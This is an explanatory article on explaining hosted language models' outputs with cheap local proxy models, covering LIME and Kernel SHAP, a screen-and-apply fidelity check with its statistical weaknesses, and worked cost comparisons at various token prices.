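# Explaining expensive hosted language models with cheap local ones: costs, fidelity and use in audits

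## How a closed model's answer is explained from the outside

A proxy explanation is an account of what drove an expensive language model's answer, made by experimenting on a cheaper model instead. The technique comes from explainable AI, the study of why machine-learning systems produce the outputs they do. It exists because companies keep their strongest language models on their own machines and usually charge customers per token (a word or part of a word) to send text and receive a reply.

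Customers of a hosted model have black-box access to it, meaning they can see its inputs and outputs but not its weights (the billions of numbers fixed by training) or its internal activity as it computes. Auditors often have the same access, so they have to investigate what causes the model's answers without seeing inside it. An audit here is a check by someone with a specific question about a system, such as whether a model's verdict on a loan application depends on the applicant's name. The auditor may work for a regulator, a newspaper or the company that pays for the service.

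### What the interface returns

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The Mindful Modeler newsletter post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives the example of the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", for which one model gave "No" a probability of about 36% as the next token. A language model can therefore be treated as a classifier with many classes (about 200,000 for GPT-5), and older methods for explaining classifiers can be applied to it. Those methods work best with the probabilities themselves, because a small change in the input shifts the probabilities slightly but often leaves the visible answer unchanged.

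Access to the probabilities varies by provider and model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of its interfaces, lists log probabilities as an optional output but warns that support for such options varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. On OpenAI's forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reproduces the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", and in another, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer switches reasoning off to get the probabilities. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers the use of its Claude models through software written for OpenAI's interface, the service ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves that field empty.

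Randomness adds another difficulty, because a model can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Anthropic rejects any temperature below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models, so users cannot reduce the randomness. A provider can also withdraw a model. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, after which no outsider will be able to repeat an experiment on it.

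### Why experiments are what remains

Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, distinguish global explanations, which cover a model's behaviour in general, from local ones, which cover a single prediction. ("Local" here does not refer to running a model on one's own hardware.) They also distinguish model-specific methods, which depend on a model's internal workings, from model-agnostic methods, which apply to any model without access to its internals.

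Many model-specific methods for neural networks use gradients. They work backwards through the weights to calculate how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. This can be quick and precise, but Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* that it requires access to the gradients, which a hosted model does not supply. Methods that read the model's internal activity also need access that a hosted model does not provide. An auditor could ask the model to explain its answer, but the explanation would be generated text that also needs checking.

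An auditor who can't see inside a closed model has to explain its answers by experimenting on the input. The auditor sends the model a perturbation, which is a copy of the input with some parts removed or masked, and notes how the output changes. After testing enough perturbations, the auditor uses the changes to calculate an attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output.

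Deleting a word is simple but can leave a sentence that nobody would write. Mindful Modeler describes an alternative that keeps the sentence plausible by swapping one place name for another. This swap measures the effect of naming that place rather than another, while deletion measures the effect of naming any place at all.

### LIME

The best-known procedure of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents it as a way to explain any classifier. Suppose a model has labelled a film review "positive" and the auditor wants to know which words mattered.

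LIME first represents the review as a row of ones, with a single one for each word. It makes each perturbed copy by choosing at random how many words to drop, and which, and changing their ones to zeros. It then converts each row back into text, sends the text to the model and records the probability of "positive".

Next comes the weighting. A copy that has lost one word says more about the model's behaviour near this review than a copy that has lost nearly all of them, so LIME gives each copy z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original x:

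π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

For text, D can be the cosine distance, which compares the word counts of the two versions, and σ sets how fast the weight falls away. With the weights in hand, LIME fits a linear formula g, which adds up one coefficient for each word still present. It picks the coefficients that make the weighted squared error as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the model's recorded probability, and the sum runs over all the copies. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit how many words can have a nonzero coefficient, to keep the result readable. The coefficients are the explanation. A large positive coefficient means the word's presence pushed the model towards "positive".

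The fitted formula is the surrogate. It is meant to approximate the model only for inputs close to one review.

In the original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues show how an explanation can reveal a flaw that a model's accuracy does not. Their classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen messages right. For one message, the words that drove the prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which belong to the message header and have no bearing on religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

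They also acknowledged the method's limits. If the model's behaviour is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. A formula based on which parts of the input are present or absent also cannot express every cause. For example, a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" is responding to the tone of the whole picture, not to any single patch.

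### Shapley values and the phrase "not bad"

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, and different judgements yield different coefficients. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted a principled choice and took it from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Imagine the words of an input entering one at a time. Each word changes the model's output by some amount when it arrives, and the amount depends on which words are already there. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders of arrival. For M words this comes to

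φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of words that leaves out word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and v is the model's output when it receives only those words.

Two words are enough to see it work. Take a film review that reads, in full, "not bad", and suppose the model's probability of "positive" is 0.5 when it receives neither word, 0.4 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.8 for both. (Sending nothing is a real case. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, the main study of proxy explanations, wrote into their prompt for this sort of task that the sentence may be empty.)

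If "not" is added first, it changes the probability by −0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4, and "bad" then changes it by +0.4, to 0.8. If "bad" is added first, it changes the probability by −0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1, and "not" then changes it by +0.7, to 0.8. The average change is (−0.1 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.3 for "not" and (0.4 − 0.4) / 2 = 0 for "bad". These averages add up to the difference between the full review and the empty one, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

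This exact accounting is one of three properties that Lundberg and Lee required. The second is that a missing part gets a value of zero. The third is that if the model changes so that it relies on a part at least as much as before, whatever other parts are present, that part's value does not fall. They proved that Shapley values are the only explanations in the form of a sum that have all three properties.

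The obstacle is the number of sets. M words have 2^M subsets, so a review of 20 words has more than a million. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's estimation method, gets by with a sample. It fits a linear formula to the model's answers, as LIME does, but replaces LIME's closeness weights with

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

for a copy that keeps k of the M words, where C(M, k) counts the ways of choosing them. With ten words, a copy that keeps a single word weighs 70 times as much as a copy that keeps five. Copies with nearly everything missing or nearly everything present show a word's effect most cleanly. The weight becomes infinite for the empty text and the full text, which forces the formula to match the model exactly at both ends. Fitted to every possible copy with these weights, the coefficients are the Shapley values.

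In the "not bad" case the formula must start at 0.5 and reach 0.8, so the two coefficients must sum to 0.3. The remaining two copies carry equal weight, and the best compromise between them is again 0.3 and 0. Set beside the model, the surrogate looks like this:

| Words kept | Model's probability of "positive" | Kernel SHAP surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.5 |
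| "not bad" | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Adding "bad" always changes the probability by 0.4, down when the word stands alone and up when "not" comes before it. These effects cancel in the average, so "bad" gets a Shapley value of zero despite its influence. The model's output depends on how the two words combine, which a list with one number per word cannot record. A model that ignored "bad" completely and produced exactly the right-hand column would receive the same Shapley values, 0.3 and 0, even though the two models disagree on half the table.

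Other procedures can divide the credit differently. LIME would also give 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad" if it weighted all four copies equally, but roughly 0.43 and 0.13 if each missing word halved a copy's weight. Deleting each word in turn from the full phrase gives 0.7 and 0.4. All of these results are valid, but each procedure measures something slightly different about the same four probabilities, so an auditor who reports a number for a word should also report the procedure.

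Choosing larger units partly solves this problem. If "not bad" counts as a single unit, it gets 0.3 and there is no zero to misread, but the explanation no longer shows how the words within the phrase combine. *CafGa* (Boyle et al., 2025) presents a tool that lets people set the units themselves, and participants in its user study found the resulting explanations more useful than those of two fully automatic methods.

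### When only text comes back

The explanation so far assumes that the model supplies a probability. This is easy to get for a question with a fixed set of answers if the interface returns token probabilities. Liu and colleagues read the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the first token of the reply and rescaled them to sum to one. Without probabilities, the auditor can record the returned label as a 1 or a 0. The explanation is then coarser, since "not" and "bad", whose probabilities of "positive" were 0.4 and 0.1, both count as "negative". The auditor can estimate the probability by sending each copy many times and counting the labels. With a hundred repeats, the standard error is 0.05 for a true probability of 0.5, but a thousand queries become a hundred thousand.

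LIME and Kernel SHAP can only work on numbers, so explaining free text takes an extra step. One way is to explain the reply token by token. Mindful Modeler gives the example of an eight-token question with a six-token answer, which requires 48 attributions, one for each pairing of an input token with an output token. This method also needs token probabilities to work well.

The more common approach scores the reply as a whole. The conference version of *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "scalarizers", functions that turn a text into a number. Most of them measure how closely the reply to a perturbed input resembles the original reply. In the paper's example, a model is given a short biography of Beyoncé and asked where she was born, and it answers that she was born and raised in Houston. Dropping the words about her rise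 to fame leaves the answer unchanged, with a score of 1.0. When the whole sentence that mentions Houston is dropped, the model replies that the answer is not in the context, and the score falls to 0.01. LIME or Kernel SHAP can then use such scores as before.

A third copy in the same illustration keeps "Born in Houston" but omits "and raised". The model replies that she was born in Houston, which answers the question equally well but scores only 0.4. Similarity scores depend on both wording and substance, in proportions that vary by scorer. Often, a small auxiliary model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is then the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Liu and colleagues did this with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and limited answers to 20 tokens. Other scorers estimate whether one text logically implies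 the other.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed explanations with text-only scorers and with the log probability of the original answer, on models where both were possible. Some of the text-only explanations came close to the probability-based ones, which suggests that a lack of probabilities need not make explanations much worse. The choice of scorer still matters, because people in their human evaluation judged some scorers more faithful than others that had looked equivalent in the automated tests.

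### How many queries one explanation takes

The analyst chooses how many perturbed copies to use, and using fewer makes the result noisier. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, explaining a model made of many decision trees with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 copies for each explanation, with both LIME and Kernel SHAP. Mindful Modeler puts the minimum for Shapley values at a couple of hundred calls.

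Better sampling can reduce the number of calls needed to explain an answer. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had language models assess loan applications with 21 features each, and compared two estimation methods. The one they chose adds the features one by one in a random order, which takes 22 steps including the starting point. It does this for four orders and fills in the missing features in five different ways at each step, so one explanation takes 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls. They estimated that Kernel SHAP would take about 2,205 calls for the same application.

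Larger units also reduce the number of queries. Monteiro Paes and colleagues adapted LIME to use five or ten times as many copies as units. They start with whole sentences and break only the most important ones into phrases or words, so the first pass over a 20-sentence article needs 100 to 200 queries.

Explaining one answer still takes hundreds of queries, and an audit rarely covers only one. Even 50 inputs, at 1,000 copies each, require 50,000 queries, which Liu and colleagues estimate would cost more than $100 at GPT-4o's prices.

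The proposed method keeps the sampling the same but sends the queries to a different model. The analyst sends the 1,000 copies to a small open model, such as one of the smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which runs on a single consumer graphics card. LIME or Kernel SHAP fits its formula to the small model's answers, and the analyst reads the coefficients as an explanation of GPT-4o. GPT-4o is the target model, and the small model is the proxy model. The result is called a proxy explanation, while a direct explanation comes from querying the target itself. The analyst can easily combine a proxy with sampling methods that need fewer queries.

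A proxy explanation uses two approximations that are easy to confuse, the proxy and the surrogate. The proxy is a small but complete language model that can answer any query and stands in for the large one. The surrogate is the short linear formula that LIME or Kernel SHAP fits near one input to approximate the proxy.

Liu and colleagues base their case for using a proxy on research that found that language models from different makers behave alike on similar inputs. Because this may not hold for a particular proxy, they screen each one before relying on it. The "not bad" table shows why screening is necessary. A proxy can match the target's score of 0.8 for the full phrase and still respond quite differently to "not" and "bad" on their own, and LIME and Kernel SHAP build the explanation from the responses to such fragments.

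## How a cheap model's explanation is checked before use

Liu and colleagues screen a proxy using a procedure they call "screen-and-apply". The analyst checks the proxy once in advance on the whole task, then again on each input that needs explaining. If the proxy fails the task check, the analyst drops it. If it passes but fails on a particular input, the analyst pays for a direct explanation of that input instead.

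How well a proxy's explanations predict the expensive model's labels can depend heavily on the choice of proxy. In a January 2026 preprint, Liu and colleagues used LIME explanations from various small models to predict how GPT-4o would label perturbed sentences from film reviews. Explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 7 billion weights, predicted GPT-4o's label about 89% of the time. Those from the half-billion-weight version did so only 26% of the time, far worse than guessing between "positive" and "negative". Yet they predicted the smaller model's own labels 99% of the time, which suggests that it gave nearly every sentence the same label.

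### The check on the whole task

The task check compares the fidelity of proxy explanations with that of direct ones. Fidelity here is the share of an input's perturbed copies for which the explanation's surrogate correctly predicts the target's answer. A proxy explanation doesn't have to match a direct one, but on average it must reach a set fraction of its fidelity, written τ. Liu and colleagues set τ at 0.9. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

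1. Draw an input at random and send it to both models. If their answers differ, discard it and draw another.
2. Make a direct explanation and a proxy explanation of the input, and measure the fidelity of each to the target.
3. Compute d = proxy fidelity − τ × direct fidelity.
4. Take the mean m and the standard deviation s of the n differences collected so far, and compute the confidence interval m ± t · s/√n. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.
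5. Accept the proxy if the whole interval lies above zero, and reject it if the whole interval lies below. Otherwise return to step 1. If the result is still undecided after N inputs, reject the proxy.

The published settings are a confidence level of 95% and a maximum N of 50.

Suppose that the direct explanation of one input has a fidelity of 0.90 and the proxy explanation 0.86. The bar is 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81, so d is 0.86 − 0.81 = 0.05. After ten inputs, the mean of d is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.06. With nine degrees of freedom, t is 2.26, and the interval extends 2.26 × 0.06/√10 = 0.043 on either side of the mean. The interval, from about 0.007 to 0.093, is entirely above zero, so the analyst accepts the proxy. With the same mean and standard deviation after only five inputs, the interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.12. It would include zero, so the analyst would continue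 sampling.

Comparing the two explanations on the same inputs makes the test more sensitive. Some inputs are hard to explain with any linear formula, so both explanations tend to have low fidelity on them. Subtracting one fidelity score from the other for each input removes much of this shared variation, so the analyst needs fewer inputs to reach a decision.

### Screening several proxies at once

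Each input in the task check is expensive, because the analyst needs the target's answers on all 1,000 of its perturbed copies.

The target model's answers don't depend on which proxy is being tested, so Liu and colleagues store them in a shared buffer with the inputs and perturbed copies that produced them, and check the buffer before paying for a new query. The fidelity of the direct explanation is also the same for every proxy. For each new candidate, the analyst recomputes only the proxy's side of the comparison, on their own hardware. Testing five candidates on the same 50 inputs would take 50,000 target queries with the buffer and 250,000 without it.

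The test inputs for different proxies will usually overlap only partly, because each proxy is tested only on inputs where it agrees with the target, and different proxies agree with it on different inputs. An analyst can limit the extra queries by working through the inputs in the same order for every candidate.

Liu and colleagues have also released the perturbed samples and model outputs from their main experiments as a dataset called XLLM-Bench. Others can use it to test different screening rules on those tasks without paying for the target model's answers again.

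### The check on each input

Once a proxy has passed the task check, the analyst compares its answer with the target's on every input to be explained. This takes one query to the target per input, which an auditor has usually made already to get the answer that needs explaining.

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for comparing the models' answers. The reasons one model chose B don't explain why another chose C. Disagreement on an input also suggests that the models behave differently on slight variations of it, which would make the proxy's explanation less faithful.

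Their results on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, show the effect of the check. The table gives the fidelity of LIME explanations of GPT-4o on five high-school subjects, with Qwen 2.5 7B as the proxy. The last column is the proxy's fidelity on questions where both models gave the same answer, divided by the direct fidelity.

| Subject | Proxy, all questions | Proxy, same-answer questions | Direct | Proxy as share of direct |
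|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 58.6% | 73.4% | 80.4% | 91% |
| Computer science | 76.4% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 95% |
| Microeconomics | 78.9% | 83.0% | 89.7% | 92% |
| Psychology | 79.8% | 83.4% | 90.6% | 92% |
| World history | 82.7% | 85.2% | 96.8% | 88% |

In chemistry the check adds almost 15 percentage points and brings a poor proxy up to the bar. The gain is between two and four points in the other subjects. (The direct figures cover all questions, including those on which the models disagree, so the last column only approximates the quantity in the task check.)

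The check is still weak, because it compares only one answer while the explanation depends on a thousand others. Two models choosing at random between "positive" and "negative" would agree half the time. A proxy that matched the target only on the full phrase "not bad" would also pass. If the models disagree, there is good reason to reject the proxy's explanation, but their agreement is a much weaker reason to trust it, since they can reach the same answer for different reasons.

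The check also assumes that each model always gives the same answer to the same input. Liu and colleagues treat both models as deterministic "for simplicity", but a hosted model often isn't. If it answers "positive" with a probability of 55%, a proxy that always answers "positive" will pass the check only 55% of the time. An analyst who can see the probabilities can compare each model's most likely label instead. Without them, the analyst would have to repeat the query on close cases.

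For a stronger check, which isn't part of the published method, the analyst could send the target 50 of the 1,000 perturbed copies and count how often the proxy explanation predicts the target's answers. At a true fidelity of 86%, the standard error would be about five points, too large to tell 86% from 81%, but the check would usually detect an explanation with a fidelity of 60%. Running it on every input would cost a twentieth as much as explaining every input directly, so the total saving could never exceed a factor of 20.

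### What counts as the same answer in free text

Liu and colleagues write the "same answer" condition as f(x) = f′(x), where f is the target and f′ the proxy, and apply it to every kind of task. They never define what counts as the same answer for free text, where the meaning is not as obvious as it is for labels and multiple-choice questions.

Read literally, the formula would require identical wording, so "Paris" and "Paris, France" would count as a disagreement. The reported costs make this reading implausible. In one task, which used 200 factual questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset, the cheapest result with LIME and GPT-4o came from the half-billion-weight Qwen model. The total cost, including screening and fallback, was about a twelfth of the cost of explaining everything directly. That would pay for direct explanations of about 16 questions, so the two models must have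 counted as agreeing on at least 184, or 92%. Such a small model is very unlikely to have matched GPT-4o word for word that often.

The check must have used a looser rule, and there are at least two possibilities. The analyst might count two answers as the same when the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a cutoff. Liu and colleagues already score replies by such similarities, but they state no cutoff for agreement. Or f(x) might be the similarity score itself. If each model's replies are scored against its own original reply, both models score exactly 1 on an unaltered input, so every input passes automatically.

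These rules offer very different levels of protection. A strict cutoff would trigger the fallback for many harmless differences in wording, while a loose one might treat two answers as equivalent when they differ only in a date. The automatic version does not check the input. Anyone using the method on free text therefore has to choose a rule and report it, preferably after comparing it with human judgements on a sample of answer pairs.

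### How often the screening is right

Liu and colleagues tested the task check by comparing its results with the proxies' actual fidelity on each task. They measured precision, the share of accepted proxies that had the required fidelity, and recall, the share of proxies with the required fidelity that the check accepted.

Precision averaged 98.9% over the two explanation methods and three datasets. It was 100% in four of the six combinations and lowest, at 94.1%, for LIME on Natural Questions. The few proxies that the check wrongly accepted averaged over 89% of direct fidelity, just below the threshold. Recall was 96–97% for Kernel SHAP but only 76–80% for LIME, so the check rejected roughly a fifth to a quarter of the proxies that would have been good enough for LIME.

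This imbalance is partly because a proxy fails if the test is undecided. When Liu and colleagues allowed more samples on the film-review data, recall rose and precision stayed high. For most purposes, it is better to wrongly reject a proxy, which only costs money, than to wrongly accept one and get misleading explanations. The lost savings were also limited, because every expensive model in the study had at least one cheap proxy that passed.

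The confidence level behind these results is uncertain. Liu and colleagues give it as 99% in their January preprint and 95% in the published version, but report the same precision and recall in both. The difference can change a decision. At 99%, the interval in the worked example would run from −0.012 to 0.112, and the analyst would have to keep sampling.

### The problem with looking after every sample

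An ordinary 95% interval is designed for an analyst who fixes the sample size in advance and examines the result once. In the task check, the analyst examines the result after every input and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero. Each additional look increases the probability of reaching the wrong decision by chance, and Liu and colleagues describe no correction for this.

Repeated checking raises the chance of wrongly accepting a proxy most when the proxy falls just short of the acceptance threshold. A single check of a 95% interval would wrongly accept such a proxy about 2.5% of the time, since only errors on the upper side lead to acceptance. If the differences follow a normal distribution, checking after every sample up to 50 raises that chance to roughly 15%. Screening five such proxies this way would raise the chance of accepting at least one to over half if their errors were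 independent. The chance would be lower in practice because the proxies share many of the same inputs.

The check is particularly weak on very small samples. Suppose that on the first two inputs both explanations predict all the target's answers. Then d is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 each time, the standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point above zero. The analyst would accept the proxy after two inputs, because the published algorithm sets no minimum. Screening does appear to have stopped early on Natural Questions. The total bill there was equivalent to directly explaining 16 questions, so if each screened question costs a full direct explanation, the screening used at most 16 of the permitted 50.

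The high precision doesn't show that the intervals are valid. Checking the results repeatedly does little harm when a proxy is clearly good or clearly bad, and precision will be high if most candidates are one or the other. On a task where many candidates were close to the acceptance threshold, more of the accepted ones would fall below it. They would probably still miss it only narrowly, like the wrongly accepted proxies in the study, so the main problem is that the claim of 95% confidence isn't justified.

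To correct the statistical problem, an analyst can fix the number of inputs in advance and compute the interval once, or use a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals designed to remain valid however often someone checks them. Both options usually require more paid answers before a decision. Requiring at least ten or so inputs would cost less and partly solve the problem, since it would prevent acceptance after just two inputs that happened to give favorable results.

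### An average can hide poor explanations

Even a flawless task check would certify only the average fidelity of a proxy's explanations. In the worked example, d has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.06. If the differences follow a normal distribution, d is below zero for about one input in five, and the explanations for those inputs fall below the threshold even though the proxy has passed. More sampling would give a better estimate of the average but would not reduce the proportion of explanations that fall short.

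The result also depends on which questions the analyst treats as one task. Averaged over the five MMLU subjects, Qwen 2.5 7B reaches 80.8% fidelity on same-answer questions, which is 92% of the 88.0% that direct explanations reach. For world history alone, the proxy reaches only 88% of direct fidelity. An analyst who screened the subjects together could therefore accept a proxy that falls short on one of them. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by selecting proxies separately for each subject, but other tasks rarely come with labels that divide them this way.

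World history has the highest proxy fidelity of the five subjects but is the only one to miss the bar, because the bar is relative to direct explanations, which do very well there. Chemistry meets the bar with a fidelity of 73%, so the explanation mispredicts the target on more than a quarter of the perturbed copies. An auditor who needs explanations of a certain quality would have to add an absolute minimum to the relative one.

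A pass applies only to the task and explanation method tested. On world history, none of the five cheap models in the study reaches 90% of direct fidelity with LIME, although Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comes within half a point. With Kernel SHAP, the Llama model reaches 93%.

The inputs used for screening need to resemble those in the audit for the same reason. If an auditor screens a proxy on ordinary loan applications and then uses it to explain a handful of disputed refusals, its average fidelity in the screening may not reflect its fidelity on those refusals. The auditor could screen on disputed cases instead, but with so few, it would be simpler to pay for direct explanations of them all.

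## What the saving amounts to

At GPT-4o's prices, 50 explanations cost just over $100, or about $2 each. They require 50,000 queries, so each query costs about a fifth of a cent. Liu and colleagues list the model at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so a fifth of a cent buys about 800 input tokens, enough for instructions, several worked examples and a question. Their film-review prompt is only about 150 tokens, including the sentence, and 50 explanations of such sentences would cost about $19.

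The number of copies matters as much as their length. In the first version of the study, *Towards Budget-Friendly Model-Agnostic Explanation Generation for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2025) assumed 5,000 copies of 1,000 tokens each, which comes to $12.50 per explanation. One explanation of the same model can therefore cost from 40 cents to $12.50, depending on the task and the settings.

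### The cost reduction ratio

Liu and colleagues measure the saving with a cost reduction ratio, which is the cost of explaining every input directly divided by the cost with the proxy. The cost with the proxy includes proxy explanations where the two models agree, direct explanations where they disagree (the fallback), and the task check.

The ratio becomes easier to read if every direct explanation costs the same amount, c. Let a be the share of inputs on which the models agree, p the price of a proxy explanation as a fraction of a direct one, and s the cost of the task check as a fraction of the full direct bill. For n inputs,

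direct cost = n·c

cost with the proxy = n·c·a·p + n·c·(1 − a) + n·c·s

Dividing the first by the second removes n and c:

cost reduction ratio = 1 / (a·p + (1 − a) + s)

Qwen 2.5 7B costs $0.07 per million input tokens through Alibaba's interface, so p is 0.07/2.50 = 0.028. Suppose that it agrees with GPT-4o on 95% of the 2,210 film-review sentences, and that the task check uses up 2% of the direct bill, or 44 sentences. The three terms are then 0.027, 0.05 and 0.02, and the ratio is about 10.4. If the proxy costs nothing, the first term disappears and the ratio rises to 14.3. The published figures are 10.33 and 14.17. (The agreement rate and the screening share are illustrative, and slightly different pairs would fit as well.)

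Disagreement is the largest of the three terms. Halving it would raise the ratio from 10.4 to 13.8, compared with 12.0 for halving the proxy's price. Even if the proxy and screening were free, the ratio could not exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 20 at 95% agreement and only 5 at 80%. Once a proxy costs a few per cent of the target's price, switching to one that agrees more often saves more than switching to a cheaper one.

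The proxy's price matters again when the target is cheap. Qwen 2.5 3B costs 27% as much as GPT-4o mini per input token. With the same agreement and screening as before, the formula gives a ratio of 3.1, close to the 3.08 that Liu and colleagues report. They report 13.15 when computing for the proxy is free.

Screening is a fixed cost, so it takes up a larger share of the bill on small jobs. In the 50-input example, a task check that stopped after ten inputs would cost 20% of the direct bill and reduce the ratio to 3.6. A check that needed all 50 permitted inputs would cost as much as the direct bill, so the proxy would save nothing. With 10,000 inputs, the same 50-input check would add only 0.5% of the direct bill.

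This matters for the use Liu and colleagues have in mind, finding worked examples that a customer can cut from a prompt. Cutting two-fifths of an 800-token prompt saves 0.08 cents per query on GPT-4o, so a $100 set of explanations pays for itself after 125,000 queries. At a ratio of 10, the break-even point would fall to 12,500 queries, but at the more realistic 3.6 it is about 35,000.

### Where the 90.5% comes from

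Liu and colleagues' main result is that proxies cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o by an average of 90.5%. They report the cost ratios in three versions. Two use providers' prices for the small models, one averaged over all the proxies that passed the task check and the other for the best proxy alone. The third assumes that the analyst runs the proxy locally and that local computing is free.

| Task and method | Average proxy, provider's prices | Best proxy, provider's prices | Best proxy, free computing |
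|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LIME | 8.74 | 10.33 | 14.17 |
| Film reviews, Kernel SHAP | 8.90 | 10.33 | 14.17 |
| MMLU, LIME | 3.41 | 4.84 | 5.62 |
| MMLU, Kernel SHAP | 3.41 | 4.84 | 5.62 |
| Natural Questions, LIME | 10.14 | 12.35 | 25.32 |
| Natural Questions, Kernel SHAP | 12.12 | 14.70 | 27.78 |
| Average saving | 83.4% | 87.4% | 90.5% |

The last row converts each ratio to a percentage (a ratio of 14.17 saves 1 − 1/14.17, or 92.9%) and averages the six results. Only the column that treats computing as free gives 90.5%. An analyst who pays for the proxy through an interface saves about 87% with the best choice and about 83% with a typical proxy that passed. A saving of 87.4% leaves a bill a third larger than a saving of 90.5% does.

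The saving also varies widely between tasks. On MMLU, an analyst using the best proxy still pays 18% of the bill even if running the proxy is free, because the models disagree more often and the task check has to be repeated for each of the five subjects. Someone who explained all three datasets would probably save less than the average, since the MMLU prompts contain a full set of worked examples and cost the most to send.

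Natural Questions has the highest ratios, but they are also the least certain because they depend on an unstated rule for when two free-text answers count as the same. A lenient rule raises the ratio by sending fewer inputs to the fallback. If every input passed automatically, a would equal 1, and the ratio would mostly measure how soon the task check stopped.

### What "free" local computing leaves out

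The first version of the study listed every Qwen and Llama model as free to use and counted only electricity as the cost of a proxy explanation. The published version gives prices for all of them except the two smallest Qwen models, and those prices are a rough guide to what local computing should cost. At $0.07 per million tokens, running the 40 million tokens in the 50-input example through Qwen 2.5 7B would cost $2.80. Treating local computing as free is justified only if doing the job locally costs less than that, including the price of the machine and the time someone spends setting it up. That might be possible on a large job for an auditor who already owns a suitable graphics card, but on a small job an hour of an engineer's time would cost more than the queries.

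The hardware can be modest. Liu and colleagues note that their models with up to 8 billion weights each run on a single consumer graphics card. AlMarri and colleagues explained four models of 3 to 9 billion weights on two cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, using 250 cases from each of three datasets. By their formula, the 250 loan applications alone required 110,000 calls per model.

Showing that the method works cost far more than using it does. Liu and colleagues report about 3,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and about $20,000 in fees for GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. The three main datasets contain 3,731 inputs, so 1,000 copies of each for both explanation methods come to about 7.5 million queries per model. Local computing is not free either. At an illustrative $2 an hour, the GPU time would add $6,000. Much of that time went on models with 14 to 72 billion weights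 that a user of the method would not need, and nobody has to repeat the experiment to use a proxy.

### The same bill at late-2026 prices

GPT-4o is now an old model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. In September, OpenAI charged $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, its small model.

Newer models also generate reasoning tokens before they answer. OpenAI charges for these tokens although the interface does not show them, according to its *Reasoning models*. In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a prompt of 10 tokens led to 148 tokens of output, of which 128 were hidden reasoning. This adds little to the cost of a single question, but it can nearly double the bill for 50,000 queries that each need a one-word answer.

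| Cost of 50,000 queries | GPT-4o | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 input tokens each | $100 | $320 | $4.00 |
| One-token answers | $0.50 | $2 | $0.03 |
| 128 hidden tokens each | none | $256 | $3.20 |
| Total | $100.50 | $578 | $7.23 |

The figure of 128 hidden tokens is only an example, and a difficult question can take many more. At 1,000 per query, Astra's reasoning alone would cost $2,000. Customers may not be able to avoid this cost, because OpenAI's page for the previous flagship, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max" but none that turns reasoning off.

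Two discounts reduce the direct bill. OpenAI charges half price for batch jobs, which take longer to return results, and this would cut Astra's cost from $578 to $289. If the start of a prompt is cached, meaning that OpenAI's servers have recently processed and stored it, that text costs $0.40 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal input price. Of the 800 tokens, 700 might be fixed instructions and examples, with only the last 100 changing from copy to copy. If the service will cache a passage that short, the input would then cost $54 instead of $320. With both discounts, the total would fall to about $156, of which $128 pays for hidden reasoning.

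Caching only works when the perturbations come late in the prompt. To find out which worked examples to cut, an analyst has to remove examples from copies of the prompt, so the copies differ almost from the start and have little shared text for OpenAI to cache.

If the hosted model doesn't return probabilities, estimating them could cost more than anything in the table. Repeating every query a hundred times to do so would cost $57,800 for 50 explanations. A locally run proxy supplies probabilities at no extra charge, but they are the proxy's probabilities rather than the hosted model's.

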